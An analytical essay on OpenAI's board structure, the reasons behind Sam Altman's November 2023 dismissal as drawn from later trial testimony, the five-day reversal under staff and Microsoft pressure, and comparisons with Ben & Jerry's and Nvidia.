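The directors had almost nobody working for them. After the 2019 change, OpenAI LP employed most of the staff, including the safety researchers, who reported through its management to Altman. The nonprofit kept some educational programmes and policy work. JBizNews reports that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said at the 2026 trial that he had not been aware of any full-time employees at the nonprofit before March 2026. Nadella did not run the nonprofit, so his testimony is weaker evidence than its payroll would be, but it is consistent with the 2019 arrangement. Under that arrangement, a director who doubted a safety test would have had to ask the executives' own staff to check it.

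The board also had no routine veto over releases. It could have blocked one, because it controlled the company that managed the business. But none of the main governance provisions OpenAI published required the directors to approve a model before its release, and the example OpenAI gave of a decision reserved for directors without a financial stake was paying out profits. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint safety board that reviewed deployments, but it was separate from the nonprofit's board, whose directors had to raise any objection themselves.

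OpenAI also depended on Microsoft for its computing power and much of its money. Fan and Nguyen write that a large part of Microsoft's investment came as purchases of cloud computing instead of cash. They cite a November 2023 report that OpenAI had received only a fraction of the latest $10 billion. Microsoft had no seat on the board and no vote, but it owned machines that OpenAI needed to train and run its models. The directors could make decisions that Microsoft disliked, but they could not replace the computers if Microsoft withdrew them.

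The employees had money at stake too. Under the standard terms of the Aestas agreement, a quarter of a member's interest vested, or became theirs to keep, after one year, and the rest vested monthly over the next three. By autumn 2023, investors were discussing a valuation of $80 billion to $90 billion for OpenAI. Staff had signed papers that put the mission first, but many stood to become rich if the company kept growing, and a board that slowed its growth would be asking them to give up some of that money.

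Aprill and colleagues conclude that even the most careful structure is worthless unless directors carry out their duties, and that outsiders would find it hard to tell whether they were doing so. Some charities can be judged by whether a subsidiary pays them its income each year, but there is no such simple measure for OpenAI's purpose.

### A shrinking board

In March 2019 the board had eight members. Three worked for OpenAI: Altman, Greg Brockman (chairman and chief technology officer) and Ilya Sutskever (chief scientist). The other five were Adam D'Angelo, Holden Karnofsky, Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Tasha McCauley. These outsiders could outvote the executives five to three.

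Karnofsky left in 2021. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, and Will Hurd, a former congressman, joined that year, bringing the board to nine. Three outsiders, Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd, left in 2023. Hoffman left in March because his venture capital investments might conflict with OpenAI's interests. The board did not fill the three seats before November.

The six remaining directors were Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and three outsiders. The outsiders were Toner; D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; and McCauley, a former chief executive of GeoSim, which makes digital models of cities.

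Fan and Nguyen question the outside directors' independence. D'Angelo was developing Poe, a chatbot platform that they regard as a competitor to OpenAI. A competing business might be a conflict of interest, though D'Angelo has described the relationship as more of a collaboration. Toner and McCauley had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose followers often worry about catastrophes from AI. Fan and Nguyen argue that this outlook may have led the board to neglect practical problems. That is plausible, because a small group with similar views can easily miss what others would notice. But concern about catastrophe is hardly a conflict of interest for the director of a charity whose purpose is safe AI.

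By November 2023, only three of OpenAI's six directors came from outside the company, one short of a majority. To overrule Altman, the chief executive, they needed the vote of one of the two senior colleagues who sat on the board with him. OpenAI nevertheless described its board as "majority independent", and pointed out that even Altman held no equity directly.

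## Why OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023

The three outside directors got the fourth vote they needed from Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. On Friday 17 November 2023, the four dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him and the chairman, Greg Brockman, from the board. They acted because they had stopped believing what Altman told them, including some of what he said about safety, rather than because of a decision about a model.

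Nearly everyone who has described the board's reasons had a stake in the matter. The best evidence is sworn testimony, most of it from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which a jury heard in spring 2026.

### The chief scientist's memorandum

*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, a post on the forum LessWrong, contains parts of Sutskever's deposition of 1 October 2025. He said he had considered replacing Altman for at least a year but had made no plan, because it did not seem feasible. He was waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". That happened after several board members left. Sutskever could not remember which ones, but Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd all left in 2023.

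According to Fortune (2026), Toner testified that one starting point for the dismissal was Sutskever coming to her with his concerns. He then talked to all three outside directors. One of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots, and Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo in response. On its first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. He wrote a similar memo about Brockman. Sutskever answered "Termination" when Musk's lawyer asked what action he had thought appropriate.

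Sutskever sent the memorandum only to the outside directors, as a disappearing email, because he was afraid it would leak. He kept it from Altman because he expected Altman to find a way to end the discussions.

This secrecy left the memorandum largely untested. Most or all of the screenshots, and much of the story around them, came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. For example, Sutskever wrote that Y Combinator, the start-up investor that Altman used to run, had pushed Altman out for similar behavior. Murati had told him this, based on a conversation with another executive, Brad Lightcap, but Sutskever did not ask Lightcap about it. He also suggested in the memorandum that the directors might want to talk to two other colleagues, but he never discussed this with the directors. Sutskever had fully believed Murati, and when asked why he had not spoken to the people he named,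 he said it had not occurred to him.

Republic World's trial report, *OpenAI Showdown*, states that Sutskever spent a year gathering evidence for the memorandum. His deposition suggests instead that he thought about Altman's removal for a year and collected the screenshots once the directors asked for them.

### The announcement of 17 November

Altman had no warning that he would be fired. On Thursday, he appeared at a business summit in San Francisco (O'Brien, 2023). Brockman described the dismissal in a post on X on Friday evening. Sutskever texted Altman on Thursday night to arrange a call for noon on Friday. Every director except Brockman joined the call, and Sutskever told Altman that he was fired. Brockman heard in a second call a few minutes later. Murati had known since the night before, but as far as Brockman knew, the other executives learned only afterwards. Axios reported that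 Microsoft got about a minute's notice.

In its public statement, *OpenAI announces leadership transition* (OpenAI, 2023), the board wrote that Altman had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". It said this had hindered the directors in carrying out their responsibilities and that they no longer had confidence in him. They made Murati interim chief executive. Brockman had not chosen to leave the board, but the directors wrote that he would be "stepping down" as chairman and would keep his job at the company.

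The directors gave no example of what Altman had concealed or misstated, and they did not mention any model or danger. Their statement was vague enough that people variously guessed at financial fraud, a hidden technical breakthrough and a quarrel.

The board described its review as "deliberative", but Sutskever, who took part in it, said in his deposition that the process was rushed because the directors were inexperienced in board matters. He had not expected OpenAI's employees to feel strongly about the dismissal either way.

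### The reasons the directors gave later

Within days, two OpenAI executives denied that safety was the cause. On 18 November Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff in a memo that the decision was not a response to the company's safety or security practices, and blamed a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board. Emmett Shear, whom the board hired to replace Murati as interim chief executive, wrote on 20 November that the directors had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. Neither man was on the board, so both were relaying what they had learned from others.

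Toner gave specific examples in May 2024, in an interview published as *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation*. She said that the board had not heard about ChatGPT before its launch, that Altman had given directors inaccurate information about safety processes, and that he had not told them he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young companies. He had presented himself as a director with no financial interest in OpenAI. The company had already said, in response to questions about the fund, that Altman's ownership was temporary and that he did not stand to profit from it. Even if that is right, directors judging his independence would still want to know about the fund.

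At the trial in May 2026, Toner said the board dismissed Altman because of "a pattern of behavior" rather than a single cause. The pattern concerned his honesty and candor and his resistance to the board's oversight.

McCauley gave similar testimony. According to Piedmont Exedra, she grouped the board's concerns into lies, resistance to oversight, and complaints from senior leaders. She also described repeated crises that she blamed on Altman's behavior. When she joined in 2018, she was cautiously optimistic about the nonprofit structure, which was designed to withstand pressure from investors, but it depended on the company's leaders keeping the board informed. By 2023, she said, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us." This also worried her because she expected the stakes for AI safety to become much higher.

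Sutskever said in court that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to safe AGI", according to Republic World. His complaint was about how Altman treated colleagues and the board, but he cared about it because of the technology OpenAI was building.

### A quarrel over a director's seat

A less flattering explanation is that the dismissal ended a fight over who sat on the board. In October 2023, Toner published a paper that Sutskever remembered as praising Anthropic. He thought this "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director of OpenAI. He and Altman discussed asking her to leave the board, and at one point he supported the idea. Within weeks, he joined Toner in removing Altman.

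*Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, a TechCrunch article, reports that Altman responded to the paper by misleading another director about McCauley's view, making it seem that she wanted Toner removed. Altman partly conceded the point in March 2024, when he wrote on X that he had believed a former director was harming OpenAI and that he should have handled the situation "with more grace and care".

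Toner therefore had a personal reason to vote against Altman, which matters when weighing her testimony. But the quarrel cannot explain the whole decision, because Sutskever had wanted Altman gone long before the paper appeared, and nobody was trying to remove McCauley or D'Angelo. The episode also fits the directors' complaint. A chief executive who misrepresents one director's opinion to another in order to change the board's membership is interfering with its oversight of him.

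In his own account, Altman puts less emphasis on his honesty. In a January 2025 essay, he called the affair a big failure of governance by well-meaning people, including himself. At the trial, Musk's lawyer cross-examined him about his truthfulness and the former directors' testimony. He replied at one point, "I have heard people say that," according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

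### ChatGPT's launch

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Toner says she and her fellow directors learned of the release on Twitter, and she repeated this under oath in 2026. Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* reports that she was not very surprised, because she was used to the board not hearing about things.

Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the dismissal, replied to Helen Toner in The Economist in May 2024. They wrote that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT as a research project, and that its underlying model, GPT-3.5, had been available for more than eight months. They did not claim that anyone had told the board about the launch in advance.

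Their reply has some merit. If a model is already on sale to software developers, adding a chat window does little to help a determined attacker. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have expected ChatGPT to attract such an enormous audience, and Altman broke no published rule by not telling the directors. But a board responsible for how the technology reaches the public needs to know before a release, and Altman could easily have emailed the directors.

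The launch also came almost a year before the dismissal, while Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd were still directors. It could have contributed to the directors' distrust, but it cannot have prompted them to act in November 2023.

### The Deployment Safety Board

The most serious complaints concern the Deployment Safety Board, the joint OpenAI and Microsoft committee that reviewed new models before release. Its approval was not strong proof that a model was safe. According to Lopatto (2026), Toner testified that making AI models was "more like alchemy than chemistry" and said the committee's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time. But the committee was one of OpenAI's few formal checks, so whether it had approved something was one of the few factual questions about safety to which a director could expect a clear answer.

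The first allegation concerns the winter of 2022, when OpenAI was preparing GPT-4. Keach Hagey reported in the Wall Street Journal in March 2025 that Altman told the directors the committee had approved three contentious additions to the model. Toner asked for the paperwork and found approval for only one. Hagey's account rests on interviews, and Altman's statement could have been an honest mistake, since three related approvals are easy to mix up. Even so, the directors would have continued to believe that all three had been approved if Toner had not asked.

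Around the same time, according to Hagey, Microsoft began testing GPT-4 on users in India without waiting for the committee's approval. Neither Altman nor Brockman mentioned the lapse during a six-hour board meeting. The outside directors learned of it from an employee who stopped one of them in a hallway afterward. TechCrunch also lists the test among the red flags that led to the dismissal.

In Altman's defense, Microsoft ran the test, and OpenAI could not control everything its largest investor did. It is also unclear whether Altman knew about the missing approval when he met the directors. If he knew, he withheld important safety news from them. Otherwise, OpenAI's internal reporting was so poor that an employee knew about a breach of its main release check when the chief executive did not.

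The best-supported allegation concerns GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023. Altman told Mira Murati that OpenAI's legal department had decided the new model did not need to go through the committee. Murati testified that this was false (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*). She had checked with Jason Kwon, the executive whose legal opinion Altman was relying on.

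Sutskever included the story in his memorandum, under a heading about Altman lying to Murati. In his deposition, he admitted that he had not spoken to Kwon and did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the committee, or whether Altman had wanted it to. "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it," he said. He added that second-hand knowledge can be useful but should lead to further investigation.

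Murati's evidence on this point is better than his, because she heard Altman's claim and checked it herself. However, Altman may have misunderstood a conversation with a lawyer. Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, found that the messages Murati produced mostly made her own story more confusing. Murati also described her complaints as "completely management related", which makes it harder to argue that she was trying to stop a dangerous release.

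Musk's lawyers paid David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, $1,500 an hour to testify at the trial about how nonprofits should govern themselves. They asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. Schizer said that under those assumptions, a board could not accept the conduct even if the model turned out to be safe.

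Schizer's principle is sound. A chief executive who skips a review does not know whether the model is safe. If it proves harmless, that is luck, and the next model may not be. But Schizer's role was not to decide what had happened. The testimony of Murati and Sutskever supports a claim that Altman misstated a legal opinion, but it does not establish Schizer's assumption that the model went without a review.

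### What directors heard about safety processes in general

Toner's broadest allegation is that Altman gave the board inaccurate information "on multiple occasions" about the few formal safety processes OpenAI had. She said the directors could not tell how well those processes were working.

This complaint matters most for a board's oversight and is the hardest to check. Toner said in the interview that she could not share all her examples. She may have been referring mostly to the Deployment Safety Board's approvals, in which case the complaint repeats the ones above in more general terms. McCauley testified under oath that she doubted Altman's word, which supports the allegation, but she and Toner sat on the same board and heard much of the same evidence, so they are not fully independent witnesses. Comparing what Altman reported about each safety process, as recorded in the board's papers,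 with the company's own files could settle the matter.

### The WilmerHale review

When Altman returned to OpenAI, he announced an independent review of his dismissal in a message the company published. On 8 December 2023, three weeks after the dismissal, a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to carry it out. The firm read more than 30,000 documents and held dozens of interviews, including with former directors, executives and the old board's advisers. It reported back in March 2024, but the public has seen only a short summary of its conclusions.

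OpenAI published the summary, *Review completed & Altman, Brockman to continue to lead OpenAI*, on its website. WilmerHale found that a breakdown in trust between the old board and Altman had led to his dismissal, and that the statement of 17 November accurately described the board's decision and reasons. It also found that the decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security", or concerns about the pace of development, the company's finances, or what it had told investors, customers and business partners.

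WilmerHale concluded that the directors had acted within their broad discretion in dismissing Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The firm criticized them for acting on a shortened timetable, without telling important stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry, or letting Altman answer their concerns. The directors had expected the dismissal to ease the company's management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilize the company.

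The finding that Altman's conduct did not mandate removal means that the board was free to keep him or dismiss him, since a board can dismiss a chief executive for conduct that is less than unforgivable. Readers have often read more into the finding. Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024) took it to mean that the board should not have fired Altman.

WilmerHale's finding that the board's statement was accurate means only that the directors had given their real reasons for dismissing Altman. The summary does not include a judgment on whether he had in fact been less than candid.

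Taylor, by then the board's chair, told reporters that the cause was "simply a breakdown in trust", according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024). OpenAI has never published the full findings, and a full report may not exist. OODA Loop wrote that the lawyers had submitted one, but Tech Brew, summarizing a later New Yorker investigation, says the review never produced a written report.

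The special committee had reason to want the matter settled calmly, since the company had already taken Altman back and depended on him. The full board endorsed his return on the committee's recommendation. The committee's incentive does not make WilmerHale's findings wrong. Sutskever, who had little reason to flatter the new board, said he knew of nothing that made him doubt the independence of Taylor or Summers, though he was too removed from the review to vouch for it. But outsiders have to take the findings on trust, which is unsatisfactory in a dispute about candor.

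The finding on safety is compatible with what the former directors say. They complained that Altman misinformed them on several subjects, including safety. None of them has claimed that the board dismissed him because a particular model was too dangerous to release. Similarly, a bank's directors could dismiss an executive for misreporting the bank's loans without taking a view on whether the loans were bad.

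### Why oversight of safety depends on trust

The board dismissed Altman, who supplied its information, because it no longer believed him. It never vetoed a release. A veto would have dealt with only one model, and the directors would have had to rely on Altman again for information about the next one.

With almost no staff of their own, OpenAI's directors had few ways to check what they were told. They could not run the tests themselves, and even a good researcher might struggle to judge a model from a summary. They could ask whether a review had taken place, what it had found and who had disagreed. If the answers were unreliable, the directors had no sound basis for using their legal power to stop a release.

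A chief executive who gives a board only a few false reports can still hide many of the failures it needs to know about. For example, if a company reviewed 100 models and 10 failed, he could report 5 of the failures honestly and tell the board that the other 95 models had passed. Of those 95 reported passes, 90 would be true, so he would seem dependable, but the board would have missed half of the cases in which it was needed. Random checks would probably not reveal the problem, because directors who examined 5 of the 95 would have roughly a 3 in 4 chance of finding nothing wrong.

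A director who catches an officer in one false report, as Toner is said to have done over approval of the additions to GPT-4, has reason to doubt the reports she did not check, and she cannot go back and check them all. She also has a legal reason to stop relying on him, because a director who has good reason to think an officer is lying can no longer claim with much confidence that she relied on him in good faith.

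Instead of dismissing Altman, the directors could have required the Deployment Safety Board to send its decisions directly to them, hired an outside firm to compare Altman's reports with the records, or given the safety researchers a private way to report to the board. Any of these steps would have produced evidence the directors could later show employees and investors. But these steps would also have required time and Altman's cooperation, and one of the directors' complaints was that he resisted oversight. Sutskever thought Altman would make the directors' discussions disappear if he heard of them.

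That fear may have been justified, but because of it the directors did not put their case to Altman and the colleagues named in the memorandum, the one step that would have tested it. They had reasonable grounds for distrust but weak proof of most of the specific allegations, which is legally enough to dismiss a chief executive.

The directors sought a better source of information by making Murati interim chief executive. She already ran the company's research, product and safety functions, and much of what the directors knew about Altman had come from her through Sutskever. In the new role, she could have told them directly what the safety reviews found, for as long as she held the job and wanted to help them.

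## How the dismissal was reversed within five days

Murati held the interim job for two days. On Sunday 19 November 2023, the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, who used to run the streaming site Twitch, and on Monday she signed a letter demanding that they resign. By late Tuesday the directors had agreed to take Altman back. They gave way because nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave and Microsoft had offered jobs to everyone who did, though nobody had a legal right to overrule the board.

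### From Friday to Tuesday

Brockman resigned on Friday, hours after the board dismissed Altman. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, published a statement that day promising to keep working with OpenAI under its new leaders. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) reports that Microsoft privately pressed hard for Altman's return. Thrive Capital, a venture capital firm, led other investors in a campaign to bring him back.

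Altman went home to San Francisco and set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile". He has claimed that he was ready to accept his dismissal until others drew him back into the fight. The blogger thezvi doubts this in *OpenAI #16* and quotes The New Yorker's report that Altman said his phone records showed more than twelve hours of calls a day. People on one tense call recalled that the board pressed him to admit a pattern of deception and that he answered, "I can't change my personality." Altman does not remember the exchange.

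According to some news reports on Saturday, the directors already wanted Altman back. They talked with him and OpenAI's senior managers but reached no agreement that weekend. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that it "cannot be your duty to allow the company to die". One of them replied that the company's destruction could be consistent with the board's mission.

That director was Toner, who later said she was responding to "intimidation tactics" by an OpenAI lawyer, according to The Decoder's *The reason for firing Sam Altman was "to strengthen OpenAI"*. *One of the two female OpenAI board members* (Robison, 2023) reports that the lawyer had argued the directors would breach their fiduciary duties if they stayed and the company fell apart. Toner had the stronger legal argument, because the directors' duty was to the mission. But her remark alarmed the staff, who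 repeated it in their letter on Monday.

Sutskever later testified that the directors also considered a proposal that weekend to merge OpenAI with Anthropic and put Anthropic's leaders in charge. He opposed it, and the proposal soon fell through.

On Sunday, the directors appointed Shear and told employees in a memo that dismissing Altman was "the only path to advance and defend the mission of OpenAI". Overnight, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft, "together with colleagues", to lead a new AI research team.

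The staff's letter followed on Monday 20 November. Fried and Reiter count 700 signatures from 770 employees, while Fan and Nguyen give nearly 670 out of 700, so more than nine in ten had signed by either count. Murati, Lightcap and Kwon were listed among the first signatories. The signatories threatened to move to Microsoft, which had assured them of "positions for all OpenAI employees", unless the whole board resigned and Altman and Brockman returned. They also wanted two new lead independent directors and suggested Bret Taylor, a former chair of Twitter, and Will Hurd, a former OpenAI director.

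The signatories attacked the directors' competence and complained that the board had never given them written evidence for its allegations, despite many requests. They also rejected the idea that OpenAI was moving too fast to consider safety.

Sutskever signed the letter and wrote publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal. The outside directors still held three of the four remaining board seats, so his changing sides did not undo their decision. But he was the only remaining director who worked at OpenAI, and without him the others had nobody inside the company to defend the dismissal.

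Shortly after 10 p.m. on Tuesday in San Francisco, OpenAI announced on X that it had reached an agreement in principle. It was already Wednesday on the east coast, which is why many accounts date the settlement to 22 November.

### The terms of the settlement

Altman returned as chief executive and Brockman as president, but neither got his board seat back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, although he had voted to dismiss Altman, and two new directors joined him: Taylor, as chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Altman also accepted an independent review of the events.

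The outside directors won some concessions in return for reinstating Altman. The staff had demanded that every director resign, but one stayed. Half of the old board had been OpenAI executives, while the new one had no employees on it, so on paper it was better placed to overrule Altman.

Some of these gains were temporary. On 29 November, OpenAI said that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer on the board. Altman regained his own seat in March 2024, after the review. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, has since said that Altman selected OpenAI's current board, according to Gioino (2026) in *Harvard Law*. That is too strong, at least for D'Angelo, who still sits on it. But Taylor's name came from a letter demanding Altman's return, and the new directors knew that directors who dismissed Altman had lost their seats.

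### What gave the staff, Microsoft and investors their leverage

A researcher who resigns alone over a chief executive's dismissal changes very little and may give up unvested shares. If 700 people leave together, they take most of the company's value with them and can keep working with their colleagues. California law made leaving easier because it voids most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor.

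The staff also had money at stake. OpenAI was arranging for employees to sell some of their shares, while investors were discussing a valuation of $80 billion to $90 billion. The shares had no public market, so employees rarely had a chance to sell them. If the company collapsed, an employee whose shares were worth $2 million at that valuation could have lost nearly all of that money. Restoring Altman was the obvious way to save the sale. The signatories may have been sincere in supporting him, but the number of signatures is poor evidence about his honesty because staff also had a financial reason to sign.

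Microsoft made the staff's threat to leave believable. It had the computers they needed, a licence to the models they had already built, and enough money to pay them. It did not have to threaten to cut off OpenAI's computing power. By offering everyone a job, it removed the main risk of signing the letter, which was ending up unemployed or separated from the rest of the team.

Nadella probably preferred to see Altman back at OpenAI, so Microsoft's offer to hire the staff was most useful if it never had to carry it out. Fried and Reiter put Microsoft's stake in the operating company at 49%, and hiring the staff would have wrecked that investment. Microsoft would also have had to pay high salaries, and perhaps give shares, to hundreds of people.

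Other investors could refuse to put more money into OpenAI, but that would have taken months to hurt the company. Thrive could apply pressure sooner because it was expected to lead the purchase of the employees' shares, and any doubt about that purchase affected the staff at once.

The directors made this pressure harder to resist by explaining so little. An employee deciding whether to sign on Monday could see what the dismissal might cost her, but had only a sentence about candor to weigh against it. Al-Sibai points out in *Ex-OpenAI Board Member Refuses to Say Why She Fired Sam Altman* that Toner was still terse about the reasons in December. Although the directors could not change who owned the computers or when the shares would be sold, they could have published examples to support their statement about candor.

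### Whether the directors should have held firm

A rough calculation with invented numbers illustrates how the directors' position changed over the weekend. Suppose a director scores each outcome from 0 to 100 by how well it serves OpenAI's mission. She gives 100 to an intact company under a chief executive she trusts, 40 to an intact company under Altman with a new board, and 10 to an OpenAI left empty after its staff follow Altman to Microsoft.

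If the board yields, she gets 40. If it holds firm, she gets 100 when the staff stay and 10 when they leave, so her expected score depends on how likely they are to leave.

| Situation | Chance that staff leave | Score if they leave | Expected score for holding firm | Score for yielding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friday, when the board expects little reaction | 20% | 10 | 82 | 40 |
| Monday, after the letter and Microsoft's offer | 90% | 10 | 19 | 40 |
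| Monday, if Microsoft had made no offer and the staff scattered | 90% | 40 | 46 | 40 |

On Friday, holding firm looks twice as good as yielding. It remains the better choice unless the chance of a mass departure exceeds two in three, and the letter made a higher chance easy to believe. But signing a letter is easier than leaving a job, and some of the signatories would probably have stayed.

Once a mass departure is nearly certain, the result depends mostly on whether an empty OpenAI would serve the mission better than one run by Altman. In the last row, the director expects to lose almost everybody but should still hold firm, because she thinks the work would slow down or pass to more careful companies. Toner's remark about destruction makes sense on that assumption. Microsoft's offer undermined the assumption, because the same people would have continued the same work inside an ordinary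 company, with no nonprofit above them and no cap on profits.

The score for yielding is also debatable. By giving way, the directors showed future executives and investors that a mass threat works, which would weaken any later board that tried to stop a release. A director who took that seriously might score yielding at 15 instead of 40, and then even the 19 in the middle row would be better. But the terms the directors won should raise the score. Their choice to bargain was reasonable given what they knew on Tuesday, and they made most of their mistakes before they faced it.

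### Whether the structure could ever have worked

Several legal scholars think no board in this position can hold out for long. Fried and Reiter collect their arguments and partly disagree with them. Roberto Tallarita wrote in Harvard Business Review in December 2023 that even creative structures "will struggle to tame the profit motive" in companies that need so much cash. An unsigned note in the Harvard Law Review describes employees with shares as "superstakeholders", who will care more about profit than about the mission. Gad Weiss adds that investors who pay in stages can demand less caution before making the next payment.

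Even a board that made no mistakes would still face employees with shares, a supplier with its own plans, and investors who expected a return if it delayed a valuable model. Sutskever and Murati, who lived through the episode, may have drawn the same lesson. Both left OpenAI and founded AI companies, and Gioino notes that neither gave mission-minded outsiders power over investors.

But one long weekend is too little evidence to conclude "never." OpenAI later planned to make the nonprofit a shareholder without control, but in 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware insisted that the nonprofit keep control. Its legal rights were much harder to remove when a public official was willing to defend them. In November 2023, no official stepped in while the directors were deciding whether to resign.

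The board might also have succeeded if it had prepared better, with a permanent successor ready, a written account with a few documented examples, and a plan to call Nadella and the leading researchers within the first hour. The letter supports this view, because the signatories complained about the lack of evidence and the way the board had acted, without arguing that a chief executive may mislead his directors.

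Murati's signature on the letter is the hardest to explain this way, because much of the evidence against Altman came from her. The directors may have failed to find out whether she would support them publicly. She may also have decided, like the others, that the company would not survive without Altman.

The directors' fear of alerting Altman does not explain their silence after they dismissed him. They could have written two pages of reasons in advance without involving any outsiders, except perhaps a lawyer. No one can know whether those pages would have kept the staff from turning against the board, but writing them was the easiest thing the board could have tried. Without them, even a sympathetic employee had little basis for defending the dismissal.

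Others believe the reversal corrected a bad decision. The employees worked with Altman every day, while the outside directors saw him at meetings, and most of the specific allegations rested on evidence the board had not checked. Sutskever, who wrote the case against Altman, changed sides. Directors who misjudged almost their entire staff may also have misjudged other things about the company.

However, most employees had seen even less of the evidence than the directors had. Each new signature also made it easier for others to sign and harder to refuse. The letter showed that OpenAI could not function without Altman's supporters. This gave the directors good reason to doubt that the dismissal would work, but no new evidence about whether he had been candid with them.

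*OpenAI Helen Toner Speaks*, a forum post replying to Toner's 2024 interview, argues that if Altman lied to other directors to get Toner off the board, the board had to fire him, however badly the attempt turned out. A milder response might have been enough for a first offence, but a board that lets its chief executive change its membership by deception will soon be unable to respond at all.

On 4 November 2026, Toner told The Verge's podcast that she would of course make the same decision again, and that the directors had known it would be painful. Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026) also reports her view that things are in a bad way if hopes for the future depend on one person being trustworthy. She wants different structures, and more people involved in the decisions. Her answer is a better defence of the decision to dismiss Altman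 than of how the board carried it out. The directors may have expected the dismissal to be painful, but Sutskever, at least, did not expect the revolt that defeated them.

### Ben & Jerry's and the risk of doing too much

Fried and Reiter fear that directors who guard a mission will do too much, whereas most critics fear that they will do too little. They call such directors "self-appointed mission guardians", meaning people who choose their own successors and can override investors for the sake of a mission. They know of only three companies that have combined guardians of this kind with profit-seeking investors whose interests sharply conflict with the mission: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

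Unilever, a consumer goods group, bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000 and agreed to give it a board controlled by independent directors. They would protect the company's social mission and the integrity of the brand, while Unilever ran its finances and operations. The board and Unilever settled their differences in private for about twenty years. In July 2021, the board announced, over Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. Customers boycotted both companies, several US states sold their Unilever investments, and lawsuits followed.

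The directors also failed to get what they wanted. In 2022, Unilever gave the Israeli company, whose licence had been due to expire, permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls. Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble", because the guardians hurt the investors and achieved the opposite of their own aim.

OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman partly out of concern for safety, and nearly wiped out the investors by doing so. Altman returned, while most of the directors left, followed later by some of the researchers most concerned with safety. "I'm not saying these people were bad people," Fried told Gioino, but he thinks their attempt to make OpenAI safer made it less safe overall.

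The paper's warning about backfiring is useful, and the numerical example above shows how it can happen. The paper's evidence of harm at OpenAI is weaker. The investors only came close to a disaster. Showing that the directors set back the mission would also require knowing what Altman and the researchers would have done if nobody had challenged him. Murati described her complaints as managerial, so her departure is an uncertain example of lost concern for safety. Fried and Reiter accept that the directors might have had other motives, and that guardians at OpenAI might still be good for society.

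Unilever's losses are also hard to attribute. Gioino reports that its market value fell by between $20 billion and $26 billion in the months after the announcement, but in January 2022 investors also punished the company for its failed £50 billion bid for GlaxoSmithKline's consumer health business. Fried has disclosed that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper, which is relevant but doesn't refute the argument.

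*Social Mission Impossible* (2024), a law review article, reads the Ben & Jerry's case the opposite way, locating the weakness in a parent company that nobody could restrain. Later events give this reading some support. Unilever spun off its ice cream business as Magnum, which in December 2025 imposed a nine-year term limit that disqualified the chair of Ben & Jerry's board and two other independent directors. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. Magnum presented the changes as good for the social mission, but Ben Cohen, a co-founder, said the owners were "actually destroying it", according to CFO Brew's *Magnum Ice Cream trims Ben and Jerry's board* (2026).

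The two readings point to different remedies for a company like OpenAI. Fried and Reiter doubt that directors answerable to people with money at risk would have dismissed Altman as OpenAI's did. They are probably right, but such directors would also have been less willing to stop a dangerous but profitable model. If people with money at risk already have too much power, directors need more protection from them, such as a regulator who can intervene quickly or a second supplier of computing power.

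### When an ordinary board loses a popular founder

Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI models, is a recent comparison. Jensen Huang, its co-founder and chief executive, resigned on 12 November 2026 during an internal investigation that raised national security concerns. Five days later, the board's chair, Harvey Jones, said the directors had accepted the resignation unanimously and did not intend to reinstate him. Noroeste's *Nvidia restituye a Huang como presidente y CEO tras voto unánime* reports that more than 100,000 people signed an open letter asking for his return. On 23 November, Nvidia announced his immediate return.

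*'I can't wait to get back to work'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the board voted unanimously for this too. But Jones remained chair, the investigation continued, and the directors created a committee of independent members to oversee national security and export controls. The directors said they had satisfied themselves about Huang's candor and that officials in Washington had helped reassure them about the security risk. Nvidia's shares rose more than 25% before the market opened.

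An ordinary board can therefore reverse itself under pressure about as quickly as OpenAI's did. Unlike Altman, Huang had resigned, and the Nvidia dispute was not about the safety of a product. Nvidia's directors could also justify taking Huang back because they had a duty to serve stockholders, who clearly wanted him. OpenAI's directors could not justify Altman's return in the same way, because they served a mission, and a rising valuation did not prove that his return would advance it.

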